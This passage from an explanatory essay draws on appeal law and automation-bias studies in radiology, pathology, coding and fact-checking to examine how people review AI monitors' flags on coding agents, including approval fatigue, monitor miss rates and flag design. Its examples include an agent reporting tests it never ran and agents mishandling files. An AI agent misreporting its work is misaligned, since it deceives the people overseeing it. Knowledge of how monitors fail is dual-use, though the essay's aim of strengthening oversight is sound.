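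The insurers overturned about 9% of all refusals on appeal (11.5% × 80.7%) and upheld about 2%. Nobody re-examined the rest, so these figures don't show that four in five refusals were wrong. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later, so an overturned refusal may not have been a mistake. Courts with a closed record would not normally accept such documents.

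Overturn rates also depend on who will check the reviewer's decision. In 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), large insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals of non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. Of the three programmes, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends a case to an independent reviewer when the insurer upholds its own refusal. A government inspector has suggested that the automatic review encourages insurers to consider appeals more carefully.

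A software team that judges its monitor by the flags developers dispute makes the same mistake as someone who reads 80.7% as an error rate. Developers may dispute only the flags they are sure are wrong, or only those that delay an urgent release. To learn how many undisputed flags are wrong, the team has to check a random sample of them.

### Letting people appeal against algorithms

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose letting an AI system make many decisions alone, with a person reviewing a decision only when someone affected by it appeals. This costs much less than having a person approve every decision, gives patients a say, and brings in facts that the AI didn't consider. For example, an algorithm that ranks patients for a kidney may be right to take distance from the donor into account, but a person could recognise that a patient in Hawaii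 will always be unusually far away.

Cohen and colleagues would also vary the standard of review depending on the dispute. The AI may be more accurate than a person at judging whether a spot on an X-ray needs a closer look, so a person should reverse that judgment only for clear error. If the complaint is that the system is unfair, people should consider the question afresh. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. It recommended less help for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, because less had been spent on the Black patients' care. One patient's appeal might not reveal such a pattern, but a central team that heard many appeals could find it.

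The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on people to appeal. Medicare Advantage patients left almost nine in ten refusals unchallenged, and those with the least money or confidence may be the least likely to object. Cohen and colleagues suggest free assistants for people who need help, and fees or penalties to discourage frivolous appeals, but fees would also deter some poor people with strong cases. Someone whose X-ray the AI wrongly passed as normal has no reason to appeal until symptoms appear.

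*Machines Finding Injustice* (Laqueur and Copus, 2020) proposes using an algorithm to select cases for review. The algorithm would learn from past decisions to predict how a court's judges usually rule, then flag decisions that most of them would probably not have made. People would still decide whether those decisions were wrong. Selecting cases this way doesn't depend on whether the loser has the money or knowledge to appeal, but it can only find unusual decisions. If most judges treat a group unfairly, the algorithm will flag the fair decisions made by the few who don't and miss the unfair ones.

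Others want less deference when a judge has used AI. In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Judge Schlegel makes a case for fresh review of every part of an AI-assisted ruling, including its findings of fact. He argues that nobody can see how the AI weighed the evidence or whether its training data was biased, and asks why a court would "give deference to a bot". He acknowledges fresh review would add to appeal courts' work and could slow cases down.

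The argument is strong when an AI has assessed witnesses from a transcript, because the appeal judges can read the same transcript. It is weaker when a judge heard the witnesses and used AI only to organise notes or draft the ruling, because the judge still has the advantage that justifies deference. The point about hidden reasoning also applies partly to people, since Laqueur and Copus observe that a judge's stated reasons may not reliably describe how the judge reached the decision.

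A fresh human decision is also not always better. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) quotes Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan as saying that Claude did "an exceptional job" on a very difficult constitutional question. This is one judge's impression of one answer, but it concerned a question of law, where appeal judges are supposed to have the greatest advantage.

### Which flags resemble law, fact or discretion

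When a person considers a monitor's flag, she is reviewing a review. The legal categories can help her decide how much to defer.

| What the monitor flags | Closest legal category | When the person should reject the flag |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent data to a backup provider, which may count as an "outside service" under company rules | Law | When she reads the rule differently and has authority to interpret it |
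| The agent reported passing tests that it never ran | Fact | When she has clear evidence that the tests ran |
| The agent should have written more tests | Discretion | When the agent's choice was reasonable |

The question about the backup provider will come up again, and the company needs the same answer each time. So whoever is responsible for the rule should answer the question without deferring to the monitor, and add that answer to the monitor's instructions.

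In the missing-tests case, the monitor may have read the whole session while the person has seen only a summary. The monitor is then in a position like the trial judge's, and the person shouldn't reject its flag on a vague feeling that the agent is usually honest. This holds only if the monitor is accurate on that type of fault. The AI judge that wrongly flagged hundreds of flight-booking conversations for missing confirmations had also read the evidence, but it deserved no deference. A person who has read the session as carefully as the monitor is more like an Illinois appeal judge reviewing documents, who doesn't have to defer to the trial judge.

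A monitor should defer to the agent or developer who decided how many tests to write, and flag the decision only if it falls outside what competent engineers would accept. A monitor that flags everything it would have done differently is like an appeals court that retries every case.

### What doesn't carry over from the courts

Shavell's argument depends on the loser knowing about the decision and having a reason to challenge it. When a monitor blocks an agent's command, the agent or its user can object, but objecting may be free for an agent, as appealing is for the 1,000 losers. When a monitor wrongly lets a command through, usually nobody objects, because the agent got what it asked for and the customers whose data it exposed don't know about the decision.

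A monitor doesn't follow precedent. If a person rejects its flag, it may raise the same flag again unless someone changes its instructions or gives it a record of past decisions. Although 85.9% of federal appeals court decisions are unpublished and generally don't bind later judges, the published ones do, and lawyers on both sides have a reason to cite them.

OpenAI's code reviewer handles as many cases in six hours as the federal appeals courts decide on the merits in a year. A human team could not write a reasoned opinion on each dispute at that rate, but it could reserve careful review for recurring questions and use the answers to settle thousands of later cases.

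The harmless error rule also needs changing before it is applied to code. An appeal court reviews one finished trial and considers whether the mistake affected the verdict. Code runs repeatedly, so a fault that has done no damage yet may do some later. A developer should dismiss a flag as harmless only if the fault can't cause trouble in future use, for example because it is in a part of the program that nothing calls.

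Software teams, unlike appeal judges, can also gather new evidence. The developer with the flag at line 142 can run a test to see whether the user stays logged in, instead of having to choose between the monitor's account and the agent's.

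## Following wrong flags and dismissing right ones

The developer at line 142 will decide whether to run that test based on how she judges the flag before she knows if it is right. Automation bias can cause two kinds of error here. She may hold back a sound change because the monitor flagged it, which psychologists call an error of commission, or merge a faulty change because the monitor didn't flag it, which is an error of omission. She may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct flag. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper from five radiology societies, warns of this mistake and calls it "algorithmic aversion".

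### Acting on a wrong flag

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The AI was simulated, and the researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a real AI system that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the marks, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark. The last two columns of the table show how often the radiologists were certain that a falsely marked artery had no aneurysm.

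| Experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Certain of no aneurysm, without AI | Certain of no aneurysm, with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Middle | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Most | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

The radiologists scored 80% when they saw a correct suggestion, not when they worked unaided, so the fall to 20% or 46% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Their overall scores were still poor. Someone who copied every suggestion would have graded 70% of the last 40 mammograms correctly, while the averages imply about 62% for the least experienced radiologists and 71% for the most experienced. These totals are low partly because the radiologists also misgraded a fifth of the mammograms when the suggestion was right.

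Long experience fully protected the brain specialists from being misled by the AI's errors, but it only partly protected the mammogram readers. One possible reason is that the brain AI's false marks pointed at loops and small branches of arteries, which a specialist can recognise as harmless, while the mammogram AI gave only a grade, with nothing specific to check. But there were only three brain specialists, so the difference may be due to chance.

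The least experienced brain radiologists also gained the most from the AI. With its help they found all the aneurysms instead of 69%, or about 11 more across 36 readings. They also recommended an MRI scan for 21 of 30 false marks, up from 9. The balance of 12 more unneeded scans to 11 more aneurysms found would be worse in ordinary work, because Kim and colleagues chose scans on which the AI had found something. Only about 2% of people have an aneurysm, so false marks would ordinarily make up a much larger share of the AI's marks.

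### Missing what the monitor didn't flag

Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience in *Automation bias in action*. The readers examined mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the AI missed 14 of the cancers in the final set of 60 cases. The readers' median sensitivity on those 14 was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

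Eye tracking showed that their fixation rate on these cases changed only slightly, from 0.47 a second to 0.44. The missing flag may have changed their verdicts more than their search, but an average over the whole image can't show whether they looked at the right spot.

A Dutch team led by Jessie Gommers found a clearer shift in attention. Radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports that their accuracy also rose. Focusing on the marked areas is efficient as long as the AI has marked the cancer.

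Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, measured both the gains and the losses from reading with AI. Three radiologists double-read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed before, but missed 39 they had found before. They also called back 71 fewer healthy women. They changed 168 readings from suspicious to clear and only 6 from clear to suspicious. About two-thirds of the 168 changes were right.

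An AI system can cause errors of omission and still reduce the total number of misses. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists each diagnosed 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without AI. They missed invasive cancer in about 54 of 312 readings without the AI and in 35 with it. But in five of those 35, the pathologist had found the cancer when working alone. The AI had given its mistaken predictions low confidence scores, but the less experienced pathologists followed them anyway.

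Programmers make similar errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 of these faults. When they handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence in it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent about six minutes on the tasks where they missed the fault and nearly eleven on those where they fixed it.

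### Effort, authority and attention

Accepting a machine's answer is less work than checking it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by having 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The group that had to type in corrections rejected fewer figures.

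The people who had to type let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Extra effort seems to discourage whichever response requires it, right or wrong. A team that makes an engineer write a reason before she dismisses a flag should therefore expect her to dismiss fewer flags, both wrong and right.

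Some people also assume that the machine is more reliable than they are. Many radiologists in the aneurysm study trusted that the makers of a commercial product had tuned it to miss very few aneurysms, so they worried little about misses. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did, and attitudes to AI predicted participants' accuracy better than age or sex did.

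That doesn't make sceptics better reviewers everywhere, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects ten percentage points more of both the right and the wrong figures than an enthusiast does. The sceptic's accuracy is then about 1.4 points higher than the enthusiast's when four in seven figures are wrong, but 9 points lower when one in 20 is wrong.

People who use agents also have to divide their attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user has her own work to do while she approves the agent's steps, follows its plan and tries to foresee harm. An agent can produce material faster than she can read it, so she may rely on quick signs of quality, such as whether the tests pass.

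### Dismissing right flags

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI system that flags bleeding in the brain. About half (50.8%) said they trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) said they trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. A radiologist who worked this way would learn almost nothing from the system, because it can correct her only when it disagrees with her.

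Their behavior may be less one-sided than their answers. In the same survey, 31% said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. But the larynx study adds direct evidence that people dismiss right answers, beyond the cancers that the London arbitrators dismissed. The AI correctly identified cancer in 15 readings where the pathologist settled on a less serious diagnosis, and its confidence was high in 12.

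*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it the wrong questions or rejected good answers, but either way they made little use of a source that scored much higher than they did.

False alarms give people a good reason to start ignoring alerts. In a survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, fewer than one in five radiologists thought the false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Hospital staff also face alarms from many other devices and programs, and Del Gaizo and colleagues note that repeated alerts can make clinicians respond less to all of them, an effect called alarm fatigue or alert fatigue.

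The engineer in the worked example would face the same problem. Her monitor catches 95% of harmful commands, but only 4.5% of its flags are right. If she reads 20 flags, there is about a 40% chance that all of them will be false. If she dismissed every flag unread, she would be right 95% of the time but would let through every harmful command the monitor caught.

People tend to miss a larger share of what they're searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The mammograms that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used in their experiment may show this effect. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the experiment, where half the women had cancer, radiologists working without AI caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. The two groups of radiologists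 had different information about each woman, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

### Approving whatever an agent asks

Developers who use AI agents have a similar problem with permission prompts. These prompts appear for certain types of action, whether or not anything looks wrong, so they differ from a monitor's flags. But with both, a busy person has to find a rare problem among many harmless cases. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

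Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The high rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because nearly all commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 would do damage, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they can be critical when a question seems worth their time.

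Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%, so having a tester review those commands would have added very little protection.

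Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Many tired users switch approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear, and some reports involved both problems. The interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people who keep approving an agent's actions may be tired or under pressure to deliver, and that a company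 could easily mistake their approvals for growing trust.

### When people follow and when they dismiss

These results conflict less than they seem to. The survey covered cases where a radiologist disagrees with the AI, which requires her to have formed her own view. But in the aneurysm study, radiologists were instructed to look at the AI's marks first.

Whether people see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own judgement matters less than one might expect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues that tested both orders. When radiologists saw a wrong recommendation first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they read the images first, they still gave up a correct reading for the wrong recommendation in 33.9%. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee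 radiologists who judged first changed only 9.7% of their grades after seeing the AI's, but that figure includes all the readings where the AI agreed with them.

A person's experience with the system probably explains more. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw ten right suggestions before the first wrong one, and Kim and colleagues showed their radiologists five correct findings to build trust, so both groups had reason to believe the AI. The radiologists who used the brain-bleed detector had reason to doubt it because they had seen many false alarms in daily work. Each group then applied its general opinion of the system to cases where that opinion was wrong.

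The two mistakes also affect the person deciding differently. Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they personally doubted, because of possible legal consequences. In the brain-bleed survey, 32% of respondents felt legally vulnerable if they went against the AI. For such radiologists, ordering a needless scan is less risky than missing an aneurysm the AI had marked. A developer with a deadline has the opposite incentive, to dismiss the flag, because checking it delays her work.

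The same people can show both patterns in one sitting. The ten British readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had missed, but they also correctly passed more of the normal mammograms that it had wrongly flagged, 39% instead of 21%. The first result looks like deference and the second like independence, but in both groups of cases the readers had simply become more willing to call a mammogram normal.

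The marks may have encouraged this, since the AI displayed anything that scored at least 10 out of 100. On one normal mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers suspected something without the AI, but only two did with it. A mark with a low score may reassure readers more than it alarms them. Because every reader worked unaided first, some of the change could also come from reading the cases a second time. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used the same order, so their results have the same weakness.

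### Warnings and training

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from the colours of cells. The task was easy, and a simulated AI repeatedly made the same kind of error. People who read that it was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than people who read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, and it made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone.

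But people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked without any AI. A warning can therefore reduce, without eliminating, the harm from bad advice. Dissanayake and colleagues also warned their programmers, in the instructions, that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, but the programmers still missed 43 of the 71 hidden faults. The warning may have prevented some misses, but there was no group without it for comparison.

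Training people about AI has not solved the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy, although the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. Dratsch told the radiology society RSNA that teaching users how a system reasons could help, but the mammogram experiment didn't test this.

Knowledge of the task seems to protect people more. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In the study by Beck and colleagues, people noticed 82% of figures with a mistyped digit but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule. These comparisons suggest spending training time on the faults a monitor is likely to miss, though they don't prove that such training would help.

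### Rotation, planted errors and fewer questions

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and teaching them to recognise their own fatigue, but they don't test either idea. Going by Anthropic's experiment, rotation could at best keep reviewers catching roughly 17% of dangerous commands instead of declining to 5%, and they would still approve about five out of six. Rotation makes more sense where people start out good at the task and get worse.

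Planted errors are faults that a team inserts to keep reviewers alert. They make problems less rare, which should help with the low-prevalence effect. In the worked example, adding 100 harmful commands that the monitor flags would raise the share of flags that are right from 4.5% to about 9%. But engineers would also have 100 more commands to read, and they would probably raise more false objections if they react as the radiologists did when half the women had cancer. The team also has to make sure that planted commands can't run.

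Seeing errors isn't enough to make people check more carefully if nobody points the errors out. Beck and colleagues first showed half of their participants three wrong figures and the rest three right ones, without telling anyone which they had seen. This made no difference to how participants judged the next seven figures. The programmers, by contrast, saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for part of that. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, feedback that overstated people's errors made them miss fewer rare targets. A team can't deceive its engineers for long, so it could instead give them their true results on planted errors.

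The effect may also wear off quickly. When a hidden fault came right after the agent's code had visibly failed on a task, programmers fixed it 12 times out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it 1 time out of 11. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a planted error every few months is unlikely to keep people alert.

A team can also ask people fewer questions. In auto mode, the monitor's quick first check stops 8.5% of harmless actions, according to Anthropic's tests on its employees' work. Adding the slower second check reduces that to 0.4%, but raises the share of harmful actions missed from about 7% to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a developer has to judge everything the monitor stops, the quick check alone would send her about 86 of every 1,000 actions, 1% of them harmful. With both checks, she would see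 about five, 17% of them harmful.

The second check keeps some harmful actions from reaching her, so it improves safety only if she catches a larger share of the ones that do. Her catch rate would have to rise by about an eighth, for example from 40% to 45% of the harmful actions she sees. That seems achievable with 81 fewer actions to read in every 1,000, but a team should test it with planted commands before relying on it.

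## How to show a disagreement

After cutting the number of flags a developer sees, a team still has to decide what each flag contains and when it appears. The monitor that examined line 142 could show its flag before or after the developer reads the code. It could state a conclusion or only the supporting facts, and it could add a confidence score or the agent's side of the argument. Researchers have tested each of these choices, but mostly on doctors and paid volunteers rather than developers.

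A good display helps people tell right flags from wrong ones, but some displays only change how willing people are to agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the way AI advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Participants dismissed the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was right in about two-thirds of those. This doesn't necessarily show poor judgement, because when advice is usually right, even someone who dismisses it at random will mostly dismiss good advice.

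### Judging before or after the AI

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested the order in which doctors answer and consult an AI in a randomised trial. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and revised them after reading where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

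The doctors who started with the AI scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after. The 3-point gap between the groups could easily be chance. On just the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI were 8.9 points ahead, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the AI scored about 87% on its own, so anything that drew doctors toward its answers was likely to raise their scores. With a weaker AI, the doctors who answered first might score higher.

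When the doctor answered first, the answers also influenced the AI, even though it had been instructed to analyse each case before considering them. Its own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases when it could see the doctor's answers, compared with 3% when it saw only the case. A team that wants to count the developer and the monitor as two independent readers therefore has to keep the developer's verdict out of the monitor's input, because telling the monitor to disregard it isn't enough.

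People can be hard to correct once they have made a decision. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* measured how often dermatologists changed their decisions after seeing an AI's advice. They kept their decision in 86% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong (487 of 569), but switched in only 10% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right (139 of 1,384). Switching gained them 139 right answers and lost them 82, a net gain of 57. If they had switched every time, the net gain would have been 815. However, doctors may resist advice whether they see it before or after deciding, and these figures don't show what the dermatologists would have done if they had seen it first.

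People's confidence in their own answers may be part of the reason. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by 42%. This held after the researchers accounted for whether the person and the AI were right. Someone with an even chance of switching at a confidence of 3 would have about a 25% chance at 5. The analysis covers only 27 people, and the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

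Whether the developer judges before or after seeing the flag seems to make little difference to accuracy by itself, which fits the experiment with radiologists in the previous section. Judging first still lets the team see what she thought on her own. But the flag then has to include something she can check, because she may not change her mind if it only states a contrary opinion, even a correct one.

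### Naming the source

Hospital researchers in Strasbourg tested whether a second reader should know who made the first judgement (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*). An AI system and five radiologists each marked suspicious areas on the mammograms of 220 women. Four other radiologists then read all the cases. They saw the first reader's marks as plain boxes, which they could accept, remove or add to. In a random half of the cases, the display also showed whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist.

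Revealing the source raised the share of cases in which the second reader corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%. The next table counts each breast separately and combines AI and human first readers.

| First reader's verdict | Readings | Changed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Correct flag | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correct all-clear | 998 | 55 (6%) |

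The second readers changed 213 wrong verdicts and 68 right ones, so they were much better than chance at telling wrong verdicts from right ones. The odds that they overturned a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague, mainly because they removed more of the AI's false alarms.

That extra scrutiny also led the second readers to dismiss some correct flags. All 13 that they dismissed came from the AI, six of them in cases where the display hid the source, so the label probably wasn't the main reason. The AI's marks may have looked less convincing in themselves, or its false alarms may have made the readers impatient. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%, against 85.0% when a radiologist did), because the AI raised more false alarms and the second readers removed only some of them.

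Before they began, the readers in Strasbourg studied a one-page summary of the AI system's accuracy and common mistakes. Without such information, an "AI" label may lower people's trust without helping them find errors. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as less reliable when its label named an AI as the author, alone or with a human, than when it named only a human. A team that labels a flag as coming from an AI monitor should therefore also say what the monitor tends to get wrong.

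The results may differ in routine work, because more than a third of the women in the experiment had cancer. The higher correction rate also combines AI and human first readers, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing that a mark was the AI's.

### Showing the verdict or only the evidence

A monitor's conclusion can mislead someone who would have judged the facts correctly. Arslan (2026) tested this in *Audit Without Verification* with six AI agents in a simulated supply chain. Each agent handled one step and reported on it, and Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps. An agent that noticed a problem described it and named the step where it suspected the fault had begun. An AI auditor then read all the reports, either complete or with the line naming the suspected step deleted, and decided which step was to blame.

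| Had any agent named the true step? | Auditor correct, with the line | Auditor correct, without it |
|---|---|---|
| No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |

When the agents were wrong, the auditor nearly always repeated their mistake, although the rest of the reports often contained enough to find the true step. Deleting the line raised its accuracy by 41.2 points. When the agents were right, deleting the line cost 14.7 points, because the auditor lost a good clue. Whether to delete it depends on how often the conclusion is right:

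net effect = P(wrong) × effect when wrong + P(right) × effect when right

Suppose a monitor's conclusions are right 30% of the time, like the flags in the first section's invented example. With Arslan's figures, hiding the conclusions would raise accuracy by about 24 points (0.70 × 41.2 − 0.30 × 14.7). If they were right 90% of the time, hiding them would lower accuracy by about 9 points (0.10 × 41.2 − 0.90 × 14.7). Hiding them would not change accuracy if about 74% were right.

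A team shouldn't adopt 74% as a general rule, because the effects of hiding a wrong conclusion and of hiding a correct one both vary. When Arslan repeated the experiment with a simulated software production line, hiding a wrong conclusion improved the auditor's performance by 48 or 61 points, depending on which model ran the agents. Hiding a correct one did not significantly hurt performance, because the reports contained enough other evidence for the auditor to manage without it. More capable auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also did 9 to 39 points better when a wrong conclusion was hidden.

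The auditor in these experiments was an AI, so applying the result to people is an inference. The deleted line also gave a location, and in practice a developer needs the line numbers even if the flag leaves out what the monitor concluded from them.

Google DeepMind tested a similar choice on people in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Paid raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Ten groups of raters saw different parts of its work or none of it. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure. It was 60.5% accurate on these, somewhat worse than the raters were without help.

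| What raters saw | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations | Helped | No significant effect |
| Verdict alone | Helped | No significant effect |
| Verdict and confidence | Helped | Harmed |
| Quotations, reasons and verdict | Helped most | Harmed |
| Two reports with opposite verdicts | No significant effect | No significant effect |

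Raters who saw the AI's quotations, reasons and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, the best result of any group. But they accepted so many of its errors on the other sentences that their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Showing only search results and quotations, which let raters use what the AI had found without adopting its interpretation, raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

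A monitor can't copy this design exactly. The raters saw quotations for every sentence, so the quotations didn't reveal what the AI had concluded. A flag usually appears only when the monitor has detected a problem, especially if the team shows flags only on conflict, so the flag itself implies a verdict. Removing the words "security flaw" makes the flag less leading, but the developer still knows that the monitor flagged something. A team could hide this by also showing notes on some sound changes, but developers would then have more to read.

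Written reasons may also discourage people from looking at the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the documents behind each one. People named the documents as the most useful information whether or not the AI gave a written explanation, but they used them less when it did. A flag should therefore show the relevant lines of code instead of describing and linking to them.

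The best display may change as people improve. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On sentences where the AI was unsure, quotations no longer helped, and the full report with the verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate than they were alone.

### Showing confidence

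The London screening study recommended showing a confidence score to help people decide when to trust a monitor, but the DeepMind experiment suggests that people don't always use scores well. The AI's confidence on the 280 sentences was never above 62%, and when the AI was wrong, raters who saw this low score with the verdict still did worse than raters without help. Low scores also failed to protect some of the pathologists in the larynx study.

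The AI's confidence score was more useful for choosing which sentences people should judge than as information to show them while they judged. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other sentences to people, so nobody had to interpret the score. This method was 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people also saw the search results and quotations.

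A score is only useful here if it reflects accuracy. DeepMind ran its fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used as its score the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict, which tracked accuracy fairly well. The human verdicts were also majority votes, with about five or six ratings per sentence, so a single developer would probably add less than those raters did.

A monitor's past record may be easier to understand than its confidence in one case, especially if the record counts errors instead of successes. On Vicente and Matute's easy task, people made errors on 13% of the samples the AI got wrong if they had read that it was wrong 20% of the time, 20% if they had read that it was right 80% of the time, and 29% if they had read neither. The wording made no apparent difference when the AI was right, so stating the error rate is a better remedy than general distrust,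 which would have led people to reject good advice too.

### Arguing both sides

People who check a flag may look mainly for evidence that it is right. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

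Participants' own research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their final answers were about 74% accurate, while someone who copied GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One freelancer, who had accepted a wrong answer, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Everyone saw the AI's answer, so the experiment can't show how much better they would have done without it. Misleading web pages could also explain some of the misplaced confidence.

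Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth. If a monitor makes a mistake, the checks it suggests may not expose it.

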